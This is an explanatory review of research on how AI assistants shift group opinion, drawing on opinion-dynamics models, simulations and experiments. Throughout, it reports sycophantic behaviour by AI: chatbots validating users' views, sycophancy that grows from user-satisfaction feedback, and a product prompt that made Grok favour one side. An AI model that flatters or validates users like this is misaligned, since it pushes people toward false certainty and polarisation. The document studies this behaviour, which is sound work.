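A product's instructions can also make an assistant favor one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues took the prompt behind a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok tended to support the stance of whichever post it was explaining, but it supported pro-life posts more. For pro-life posts, most of its statements supported the post's stance and 4% opposed it, compared with 35% and 10% for pro-choice posts. When the researchers removed a guideline that encouraged Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, they could no longer detect a difference between the sides.

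### How a small lean becomes a large shift

To find out what such edits do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt the averaging model with anchors so that people read their contacts' opinions only after AI has edited them. In the simplest version, the edit is

edited opinion = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the writer's opinion and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion the AI leaves unchanged. The slope m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the writer's distance from the neutral point that remains after the edit. With a slope of 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.8, an opinion of 0.5 becomes 0.53.

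Suppose that everyone's anchor has the same strength, λ, and that ties are balanced, so that each person has as much influence on others as others have on them. Averaging the rule over the whole population gives

new average = λx₀ + (1 − λ)[m × current average + (1 − m)ν]

where x₀ is the average of people's first opinions. In the long run the average stops changing, so the new and current averages are equal. Solving for that value gives

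long-run average = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − m(1 − λ)]

For example, with an anchor strength of 0.2, a starting average of 0.5 and the edit above, the long-run average is 0.164/0.28, or about 0.586. A single edit moves the average opinion by 0.03, but the average ends up 0.086 from where it started, nearly three times as far. The effect grows because the AI keeps editing opinions that earlier edits have already moved.

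The shift equals the bias of a single edit multiplied by (1 − λ)/[1 − m(1 − λ)]. This factor exceeds 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so strong anchors prevent amplification. The population in the illustration moves by only 0.019 when the anchor strength is 0.6. Without anchors, its average reaches 0.8 however gentle the edits are, though gentler edits take longer to move it there.

An AI can shift the average opinion without making people more alike. If everyone hears everyone equally, they all read the same edited mix, so the AI doesn't change the differences between them. But it does bring separate communities closer together. Without AI, two communities that have no contact and start with average opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 would keep those averages. With the edits in the illustration, the averages settle at about 0.44 and 0.73.

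Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions on real networks of contacts from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, the largest with more than 100,000 users. They replaced the straight-line edit with curves fitted to Gemma's edits and let only some users adopt AI. In the main example, 60% of users started out opposed to abortion. Without AI, the average opinion stayed opposed, but it became more favourable as more users adopted AI. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favoured the smaller one. The average settled in all the networks, although some users on Twitter and Google Plus kept changing their opinions.

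The largest amplification in these simulations was the factor of 8.9 mentioned earlier. In the linear formula, a factor that large requires an anchor strength of about 0.1 or less, so it probably applies to people who are only weakly attached to their initial opinions. The networks are real, but the opinions, the anchors and people's reactions to edited posts are simulated.

### A slope above 1

The slope in the paper is below 1, which draws opinions towards the neutral point. A slope above 1 would represent validation, because the edit would then exaggerate the writer's distance from that point. With a slope of 1.1 and a neutral point of 0.5, an opinion of 0.7 becomes 0.72 and an opinion of 0.3 becomes 0.28. If the anchor strength is again 0.2, the two separate communities move apart, from 0.3 and 0.7 to about 0.17 and 0.83. At slopes of 1.25 or more, the anchors are too weak to stop each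 community from drifting to its end of the scale. This extension is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

Real edits may combine a shared lean with a slope above 1. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. More than 11,000 readers then judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. Writers seemed more opinionated when they had used AI, which is what we would expect from a slope above 1, although readers' impressions don't directly measure a writer's position. Writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, so they may not correct such edits even when they notice them.

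### Learning from a model that learns from its users

In the editing model, the AI's neutral point never changes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) instead study an AI that learns from its users while they learn from it. They propose that this loop eventually leads a population to a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

In one formal model, everyone tries to estimate the same number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to all of them. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, which makes its next report even more confident.

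Whether confidence runs away depends on how far each side trusts the other's stated confidence. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. Any confidence the AI reports reaches every user at strength λ₂ and returns from each of them at strength λ₁. Over two rounds, these echoes therefore multiply it by

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

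If this product is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone eventually finds the right value. If it is above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially, new measurements soon have almost no effect, and beliefs freeze at a wrong value. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to cause this. The lock-in is permanent even though users keep gathering evidence, whereas in the DeepMind model of outdated records it was only a delay.

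The frozen belief may be only slightly wrong, however. Suppose there are 100 users and trust is 0.11 in both directions. Echoed confidence grows by 10% a round, so a measurement from the first round ends up with about 117 times the weight of one made 50 rounds later. But the frozen belief still averages roughly the first 20 rounds of everyone's measurements. By an illustrative calculation, its typical error is only 2–3% of a single measurement's. The greater danger is a mistake that all the early measurements share, because later evidence could not correct it.

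The threshold also assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence, its trust in each of 100 users would be 0.01, and the product would equal the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. They also argue that personalization would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, though, a personal AI that learned from a single user would need far more trust to cause lock-in, because λ₁ × λ₂ alone would have to exceed 1.

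### Lock-in among simulated and real users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that saw everyone's opinions and reported a combined view. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

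Some of this extremity may come from the prompt, which told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. A population with these instructions can hardly settle on a moderate view.

Opinions in a simulation may also converge because of the language model that plays the people. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), simulated people played by language models usually reached agreement, but the opinion they settled on depended on the topic and the model's biases and hardly at all on their initial opinions. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) fitted several opinion rules to discussions between language models, and the best-fitting rule depended on the model. Averaging with anchors fitted Claude Opus 5 best in all five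 runs, while a rule that drives opinions towards the ends of the scale fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best in all five. A simulation that uses only one language model therefore cannot show whether its result comes from the feedback loop or from that model.

Qiu and colleagues studied real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured how widely users' concepts were spread across it. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

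They then looked for sudden changes in these trends when the site switched to a new version of a model. The trend in their main measure turned downwards at all three switches they could test. But in a separate analysis of the most active users, which controlled for who the users were, only two of six diversity measures showed a statistically significant decline.

The loop is only one possible explanation. A new version differs from the old one in more than its training data, and people may use it for different tasks. The measure also tracks the topics people discuss rather than their opinions about them. A user who asks only about abortion for a month uses a less diverse set of concepts, but may hold the same opinion as before. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and propose randomized experiments.

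### When pooling knowledge helps

An AI that learns from everyone can also improve what people know, because each person has only part of the evidence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines when it does. In the model, each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly averages their opinion with those of their contacts. The best possible answer is the simple average of all the original evidence. The learning gap is the distance between that answer and the opinion the population eventually agrees on.

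Even without AI, there is usually a learning gap, because some people have more influence than others. Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority, and two members of the same group are four times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. If the majority's evidence averages 1 and the minority's averages 0, the best answer is 0.667, but the population agrees on 0.75. The learning gap is therefore 0.083.

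The AI replaces part of its previous output with a weighted average of current opinions, which represents its training data. People then mix the AI's output with what they hear from contacts. The table's figures are illustrations, calculated by applying the paper's formula to the example. Reliance is the weight people give the AI, and the AI does harm when the gap is above 0.083.

| Majority's share of training data | Reliance: majority, minority | Gap if AI replaces 90% of its output each round | Gap if AI replaces 10% each round |
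|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| 67% | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.037 |
| 90% | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.100 |

In the first two rows, the training data match the population. The AI helps if both groups rely on it equally, but a fast-updating AI does harm if the minority relies on it heavily and the majority hardly at all. Minority members then contribute little of their own evidence to later training data, so the AI mostly learns views already circulating within the majority. A slow-updating AI does better because its output still reflects the evidence people had before they influenced one another.

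The main theorem generalizes this comparison. Developers rarely know exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that narrow the gap across a range of fairly segregated societies and every pattern of reliance. A range of such weights exists if the AI updates more slowly than a certain speed, but not if it updates faster.

The last two rows show that slow updating can still do harm, because it also preserves any imbalance in the training data. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large as the minority, the AI always widens the gap once the majority's share of the training data exceeds 80%. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably fix this, because when reliance is low, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

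The DeepMind model seems to support the opposite advice, since slow updating made users lag behind the right answer. But the right answer changes in that model, while here it is fixed and all the evidence arrives at the start. A real assistant has to handle both kinds of question.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single AI with several local ones, each of which learns about a topic from the group that has first-hand evidence on it. The local AIs narrow the gap on every topic, and replacing them with a single AI widens it on at least one. This conclusion depends on knowing which group is informed about which topic. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found some experimental support for using several models. They divided a fixed set of training data among varying numbers of language models and trained the models on their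 own output for ten rounds. Groups of diverse models maintained their performance better than a single dominant model.

Personalization can also preserve differences. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers and AI assistants that influence each other's language. The more each assistant learned from its own writer, the more diverse the writers' language remained in the long run. The model concerns style, not opinion, but it shows how an assistant that adapts to its user can counteract influences that make users more alike.

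### Who listens to the oracle?

A shared source can make people's opinions converge only if they listen to it. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Allen Rodrigo, 2025) adds an AI "oracle" to the bounded-confidence model, in which people ignore views too far from their own. The oracle reports the average of everyone's opinions. The simulations start with 500 people whose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

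If everyone gives the oracle some weight, even just 0.01, all opinions merge near 0.5. Suppose two equal camps have formed at 0.2 and 0.8, and people ignore views more than 0.08 from their own. The oracle reports 0.5, so with a weight of 0.01, each round closes 1% of the gap between the camps. After about 200 rounds, the camps are within 0.08 of each other and merge. With a weight of 0.32, this takes six rounds.

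If people listen to the oracle only when its view is already close to theirs, it moves neither camp. In Rodrigo's simulations, separate clusters usually persisted in this case, much as they did without an oracle. The exceptions occurred when people gave the oracle little weight but were open to a fairly wide range of views. Sometimes only one cluster then remained, seemingly because the oracle drew people in slowly enough for them to bring others along.

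Whether convergence helps people find the truth depends on who has evidence. In another set of simulations, the right answer is 0.8 and everyone receives some evidence of it. Everyone reaches the truth without an oracle, and listening to one can delay them because they first gather around the average opinion. In an illustrative calculation where evidence has a weight of 0.01 and the oracle a weight of 0.32, the final approach to the truth takes nearly 50% longer.

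But if only a few people have evidence and they trust it strongly, they move to the truth so quickly that the others stop listening to them. In one such simulation, where only 5% of people had evidence, the population split. When everyone listened to an oracle, the whole population reached the truth.

Rodrigo expected better results from an oracle that learned only from people with evidence. This oracle did find the truth, but people's opinions ended up about as far from it as they did with an ordinary oracle. When people heeded the oracle only if its answer was close to their own view, an accurate answer did not help those who had already settled on a view far from the truth.

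Rodrigo's oracle gives everyone the same answer, whereas a validating assistant always stays close to the user's view, so selective listeners would heed it. If it also leans slightly towards a shared position, it could merge camps that the oracle leaves separate. For example, if its replies keep 90% of the user's distance from 0.5, a user at 0.2 hears 0.23. The difference of 0.03 is well within the 0.08 limit. If users give these replies a weight of 0.1, the gap between the camps shrinks by 1% each round, as fast as if everyone heeded the oracle with a weight of 0.01.

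## Which parameters decide the outcome?

The same assistant can divide one population and unite another, depending on how strong its influence is relative to other influences on opinion. Seven parameters determine most of the outcomes described so far. The table shows the effect of raising each one while the others stay fixed.

| Quantity | Effect of raising it | A model that shows it |
|---|---|---|
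| Validation strength | Pushes opinions outwards and, above a threshold, makes two lasting camps possible | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Shared information | Draws everyone towards one position, whether or not it is right | *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* |
| Social pull | Narrows differences, but does not itself move the average if influence is balanced | The three-force model |
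| Anchoring | Keeps people near their first opinions and limits amplification | *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* |
| Frequency of use | Gives the assistant more weight against friends and anchors, for better or worse | The three-force model with an anchor (below) |
| User scepticism | Makes false certainty rarer, but can leave the user undecided | Chandra and colleagues |
| Speed of model updating | Shortens the delay in following a right answer that moves | *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* |

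The last effect can reverse when the right answer is fixed, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

### What an anchor changes

The three-force model left out anchors. Adding one means adding the term s(x₀ − x) to each person's change of opinion, where s is the strength of the anchor and x₀ is the person's first opinion. For two people near neutral, the difference between them then changes in each round by

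s × initial difference − [s + w − c(g − k)] × current difference

As before, w is the social pull, c the weight of consulting, g validation and k the pull of information. The difference stops changing when the two parts are equal, which happens at

s/[s + w − c(g − k)]

times its initial size. As an illustration, take an anchor of 0.05 and a social pull of 0.01. Without an assistant, differences settle at 0.83 times their initial size. If validation adds 2% a round (cg = 0.02) and there is no information term, they settle at 1.25 times. Without the anchor, the same forces would double small differences every 70 rounds.

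The anchor splits the old threshold into two. Differences still end up larger than they began whenever c(g − k) exceeds the social pull, but they keep growing only if it exceeds the sum of the social pull and the anchor, which is 0.06 here. Between the two thresholds, the population becomes somewhat more divided and stays that way.

Anchors matter even more for a leaning that everyone shares, because social pull does not restrain it. In the earlier example, a population that agreed on an opinion of 0.01 drifted to 0.9 in about 270 rounds. With an anchor of strength 0.05, it stops at about 0.017. A population therefore drifts to a shared extreme only if its anchors are absent, weak or moving. If each person's anchor shifts by 1% a round towards their current opinion, the leaning grows again, though it takes about 155 rounds to double instead of 35.

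With an anchor, frequency of use affects both where differences settle and how fast. Doubling the weight of consulting in the illustration raises the settled difference from 1.25 to 2.5 times the initial difference. If information outweighs validation, with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, the same doubling lowers the settled difference from 0.71 to about 0.63 times the initial difference.

### Small changes near the threshold

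Small changes in validation matter more as validation approaches the runaway threshold. The next table continues the illustration, with the threshold at 0.06.

| Validation per round (cg) | Settled difference, relative to initial | The same if validation is 10% stronger | Rounds to cover half the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 17 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 69 |

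A 10% error in measuring validation changes the prediction by about 5% in the first row and doubles the prediction in the last row. Near the threshold, the population also takes longer to settle, so a study of fixed length would record a smaller share of the eventual change.

These figures assume that opinions stay close to neutral. In the full equation, validation weakens towards the ends of the scale, which keeps the result finite. Under the last row's conditions, two equal camps that start at plus and minus 0.1 settle at about 0.33 on either side, while the small-difference formula gives 0.5.

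The single-user model by Ghosh and colleagues has the same property, although its equation is quite different. If both switching rates are 0.5, the second valley appears at a feedback strength of 1. In an illustrative calculation, raising the feedback strength from 1 to 1.1 increases a trapped user's belief in the falsehood from 50% to 68%. Raising it from 2 to 2.1 increases the belief by less than one percentage point, from just under 90%.

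### An assistant that learns to please

In the models described so far, the assistant's tendency to validate is a fixed number. Paul Gallacher's *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous* (2026) extends the Bayesian model of Chandra and colleagues by letting the chatbot's sycophancy change with the user's satisfaction. According to *Teacher Knows It Best*, Gallacher shows that this feedback speeds up delusional spiralling and that sycophancy can arise from the feedback loop itself.

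A simple rule, invented here and not taken from Gallacher, shows how that could happen. Suppose an assistant starts out impartial. Its validation rate rises by one percentage point whenever a reply agrees with the view the user has just stated, and falls by one point, though never below zero, whenever a reply disagrees. A user who is certain of the truth gets agreement in 60% of the first rounds, because honest evidence supports her that often. At the average pace, the validation rate passes 1/6 after about 64 rounds. Above that rate, an inventing assistant can sustain a false belief, so the user is now at risk on any other question where she is wrong. A user who is certain of a falsehood has the opposite effect at first, because honest replies mostly disagree with her and keep the rate near zero.

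The loop continues only if satisfaction keeps rising with validation, and the evidence for this is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred validating replies, but in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, users found an assistant of average sycophancy more useful and more enjoyable than one much more sycophantic than those on the market. If satisfaction peaks at a moderate level of validation, the loop would tend to stop near that level. Users would still be in danger if that level were above the threshold for a lasting false belief.

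### People who stop checking

Users' scepticism can also change. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who face a new task at each of 100 steps. They can solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer first. In this model, a whole population can lose the habit of checking. The AI does not validate users, since its answers depend only on its quality and the task's difficulty.

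Each person learns by keeping a tally of correct, partly correct and wrong answers. Their trust is the score they expect from the AI, where a correct answer counts 1 and a partly correct one counts ½. When they check an answer, they add it to its true category. When they accept it unchecked, they add a smaller amount, often to too favourable a category because they miss errors. For example, a person with a tally of 6 correct, 2 partly correct and 2 wrong has a trust of 0.7. If the next answer is wrong and they check it, adding 1 to the wrong answers, their trust falls to 0.64. If they instead accept it and add 0.5 to the partly correct answers, their trust falls only to 0.69.

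People also learn from one another. In the simplest version, a person's new trust is

(1 − λ) × own trust + λ × weighted average of contacts' trust

where λ is the weight of social learning. Biswas's mean-preservation theorem applies when influence is balanced, so that the weights other people give to each person add up to 1, as each person's own weights do. Everyone's trust then counts as much in the new total as in the old one. The average stays the same, and the variance cannot rise. The expected average also stays the same in a network dominated by a few hubs, provided that people's influence is unrelated to the experiences they pass on.

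Biswas scores overreliance as 1 for each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked and ½ for each partly correct one, averaged over all tasks. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the score was 0.30–0.31 both in random networks and in networks with hubs. Hubs made a difference when people copied one another's trust directly and the hubs were unusual. When the best-connected people began as the least trusting, average trust ended at 0.455 instead of 0.530, and overreliance was 0.272 instead of 0.299.

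The population changes far more when people see others accept answers unchecked and find it more attractive as a result, an effect called social proof. In a simplified version of the model, people either accept answers unchecked or are careful. Let u be the share who accept them unchecked, p the strength of social proof, b the advantage of being careful, and θ how decisively people choose the better option. The share settles where

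u = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(pu − b)))

Two stable states are possible only if θp, decisiveness times social proof, is greater than 4. The right-hand side rises at most θp/4 times as fast as u, and it must rise faster than u somewhere for the two sides to be equal at three points, two of them stable. The advantage of being careful must also lie within a certain range. For example, with a decisiveness of 10, social proof of 0.6 and a careful advantage of 0.3, either 7% or 93% of people accept answers unchecked. If the advantage falls below about 0.26, the careful state disappears and almost everyone stops checking. Most people start checking again only if the advantage rises above about 0.34.

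As social proof rose from 0 to 0.6 in Biswas's full simulation, the share of tasks on which people checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The collapse in checking and the rise in overreliance were both smooth, and populations that started with high trust ended in the same place as those that started with low trust. Biswas attributes this to differences among people, chance, and an advantage of being careful that changes as people learn.

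The simplified equation suggests another reason, which is that the simulated population was never in the careful state from which it could have tipped. In an illustrative calculation, the equation has two stable states only if fewer than about 12% of people would accept answers unchecked without any social proof. In the simulation, at least 30% accepted answers unchecked. This lower bound comes from the overreliance score, which cannot exceed the share of people who do so.

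Biswas also compared remedies in a population that initially checked only 4% of the time. Making other people's checking highly visible raised the rate to 100%. Cutting the cost of checking by three quarters raised it to only 12%, although a sensitivity analysis of the same kind of setting had ranked this cost as the most influential parameter. Across all settings, task difficulty and AI quality mattered most.

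### What a sceptic passes on

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a friend to the model of Chandra and colleagues. After consulting the assistant, the user talks to this friend, who treats her as an ordinary honest informant. Users who knew that the assistant might be validating them almost never became falsely certain. But compared with an impartial assistant, the validating assistant still changed their friends' beliefs by 85–95% as much as when users were naive. Restricting the assistant to true facts cut this effect by roughly 85%.

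Simple arithmetic may explain the result better than Konigsberg's explanation that informed users sound moderate, so their friends see no reason to push back. The friend in the model gives every report the same weight, however confident the speaker is. With the evidence strengths that Chandra and colleagues use, a speaker certain of the truth gives reports that support it 60% of the time, compared with 40% for a speaker certain of the falsehood and 50% for an undecided one. If the assistant always validates, half of naive users end up at each extreme, so their reports support the truth 50% of the time on average. Informed users learn to ignore the assistant and stay undecided, so their reports also support the truth 50% of the time.

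In this illustration, a friend who hears ten reports from someone certain of the truth becomes 65% confident in it on average. Friends of informed users and friends of naive users both average 50%. An informed user therefore does little to spread the truth, but she does not spread a falsehood. Unlike friends of informed users, friends of naive users diverge in their beliefs depending on which user they know, which the average conceals.

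### Averages and the people far from them

In the anchored model, a modest average change can hide a large effect on a few people. In one example, leanings on the two sides balance, the anchor stays at 0.05 and the social pull stays at 0.01. Nine people in ten use the assistant lightly, so validation adds 1% a round to their leaning, and one in ten uses it heavily, so it adds 5%. Light users end where they started because validation and social pull cancel out, while heavy users end about five times as far from neutral as they started. The average leaning becomes 40% stronger. If everyone had the average amount of use instead, the model would predict a 9% increase for each person.

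Heavy users may differ from light ones in other ways. If their anchors were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the same use would take them past the runaway threshold. They may also have fewer friends to moderate their beliefs. Raising everyone's use in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to what happens to the people who choose to use an assistant most.

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a study of AI tools for business strategy, reports that an AI agent did not improve the average quality of people's work, but that experienced managers did better with it. Highly educated participants changed their beliefs more without producing better work. The tools were not designed to validate users' beliefs, so the result is relevant here only as an example of how an average can hide differences between groups of users.

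However, a badly affected minority in real data may have been no more susceptible than anyone else at the outset. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, users started out identical, and their outcomes differed only by chance.

Models differ on whether such a minority draws in the rest. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) describes a model without AI in which people vary in susceptibility. Once the standard deviation of susceptibility reached about 0.05, runaway polarization tended to replace consensus or limited polarization, apparently because the most susceptible people moved first and then influenced the others. In *ScioMind* (2026), which uses language models to simulate people, persuadable individuals changed their opinions while the core of each group stayed anchored. In Biswas's model, differences among people help make the collapse gradual.

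These results are compatible if the average person is below the threshold in some models and above it in others. Variation among people puts some of them above the threshold when the average person is well below it, and leaves some below when the average person is above it. In the first case, whether the few above the threshold change everyone else's beliefs depends on how well connected they are and how strongly the others resist change.

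### Results that survive a change of equation

The most robust result is that validation must outweigh some restoring force before it can sustain a division. That force is social pull in the three-force model, the user's own wavering in Ghosh and colleagues' model, honest evidence for Chandra and colleagues' naive user, and hearing the other group's views in Michaud and Jansson's two-group model. The agreement is more convincing because the models' equations have little in common. But each model measures validation in its own units, so a threshold from one can't be applied to another.

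In several models, conversation among people with balanced influence also narrows the spread of opinions without moving the average. This holds for Biswas's trust rule, for ordinary people in *Teacher Knows It Best* and for neighbours in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. The three results are not fully independent, because in each one people's effects on each other cancel out in the average. All three fail when the most influential people differ systematically from everyone else. Knowing who is influential is therefore more useful for predicting how the average will move than knowing how much people talk.

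Whether a population can tip depends much more on the chosen formula. With the straight-line edit in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, there is only one possible end state. The largest distance of anyone's opinion from that state shrinks in every round at least by the factor

slope of the edit × (1 − weakest anchor)

With a slope of 0.9 and a weakest anchor of 0.2, the factor is 0.72, so less than 4% of the distance remains after ten rounds. A temporary shock to current opinions has no lasting effect. Under the curved rule of Ghosh and colleagues, the same shock can permanently move someone from one valley to the other. Both rules can describe a small push near neutral equally well, and they differ only farther from neutral.

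The formula also determines how extreme a trapped user becomes, which is why the two single-user models differed on this point. Predictions of sudden collapse or rescue, and of beliefs close to certainty, therefore depend on parts of the curves that nobody has measured.

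## What do experiments say about the size and direction of the effect?

Experiments have measured some of the quantities that modellers had to assume, though mostly over a single conversation. Their results seem to conflict. A validating assistant brought people's choices closer together in the broadest experiment so far, but validation made people more certain or more extreme in several others.

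### Advice that brought choices together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of thirty. The decisions included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to give a stranger. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick ones likely to produce a particular result.

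Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away, while others first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot's instructions imitated an ordinary consumer product, and for some participants they also told it to make the participant feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message stated the leaning, so the chatbot could validate it from the start.

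Polarization here is the gap between the average choices of people who first leaned up and people who first leaned down. The table gives it in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More validating chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62.0% | 77.3% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

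The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth. With the more validating chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened the gap detectably in only one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the gap would widen.

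Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are more likely to have overlooked arguments against their own leaning, so these arguments have more effect when a chatbot raises them. In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller, which supports the idea that they learned something. A backlash against flattery would not explain the result, because the more validating chatbot should then have narrowed the gap further.

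Participants also became more certain that they had made the right choice, even as their choices moved closer together. Models that use a single log-odds value for a belief cannot represent this, because in these models a less extreme belief is by definition less certain.

When a question has no clear answer, people may converge on something other than the truth. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists analysed data with an AI agent, and a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured at each decision. The specialists followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices. If everyone's agent had had the same arbitrary preference, the specialists would probably have converged on it.

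### Experiments that found harm

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Their mathematical argument concerns users who are trying to discover a rule. Each user names a rule h with probability p(h), their belief in it, and the assistant replies with an example d that fits the rule they named. The users take the example for independent evidence. Averaged over all users, their new belief in a rule is

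Σ p(d) × [p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

The sum runs over all possible examples. The bracket is Bayes' rule, where p(d|h) is the probability of an example if the rule is right and p(d) is how often the example appears across all users. The two p(d) terms cancel and the probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1, so the average belief does not change, but each user grows more certain of one rule. If users initially give the correct rule a probability of 30%, about 30% end up certain of it and 70% certain of something false.

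Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot showed them another set of three numbers.

| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
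|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to pick confirming examples. But nobody did the task without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show that people would have done better alone. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people on their own also tend to test their guesses with examples that fit. Few real sources of advice would provide evidence as good as the random numbers, which were close to ideal.

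In Cheng and colleagues' most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. Of the analyzed messages that participants wrote to the other person, 50% contained an apology or an admission of fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

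*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a chatbot instructed to validate participants made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot instructed to challenge them had the opposite effect. The topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and a control group talked to a chatbot about dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

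Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. In this respect they resembled the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model more than the informed one. A general warning may not help much. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. The first group trusted the reply less, but it influenced both groups equally.

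### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. If validation leaves people's views unchanged and criticism moves them by one point, the two groups differ by one point. They would differ by the same amount if criticism had no effect and validation moved people one point in the opposite direction. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues cannot separate these cases because they had no neutral chatbot. The researchers considered one, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

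Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot. In an additional study with 1,099 people, one conversation about a conflict with a validating chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or make them less willing to take that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the earlier difference, although Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes. In the three-week experiment, users of the validating assistant were more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but no more certain than users of a neutral one.

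The political experiments show a similar pattern. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, some of Rathje's participants talked to a chatbot without special instructions, and their attitudes did not change. Chatbots instructed to validate participants' attitudes made those attitudes more extreme.

Different comparison groups don't explain every conflict. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, the control group also had a non-political conversation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. Trying to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but trying to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This contradicts the finding by Rathje and colleagues that validation increases certainty. The two studies used different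 language models and mostly different issues, and either difference could be the reason.

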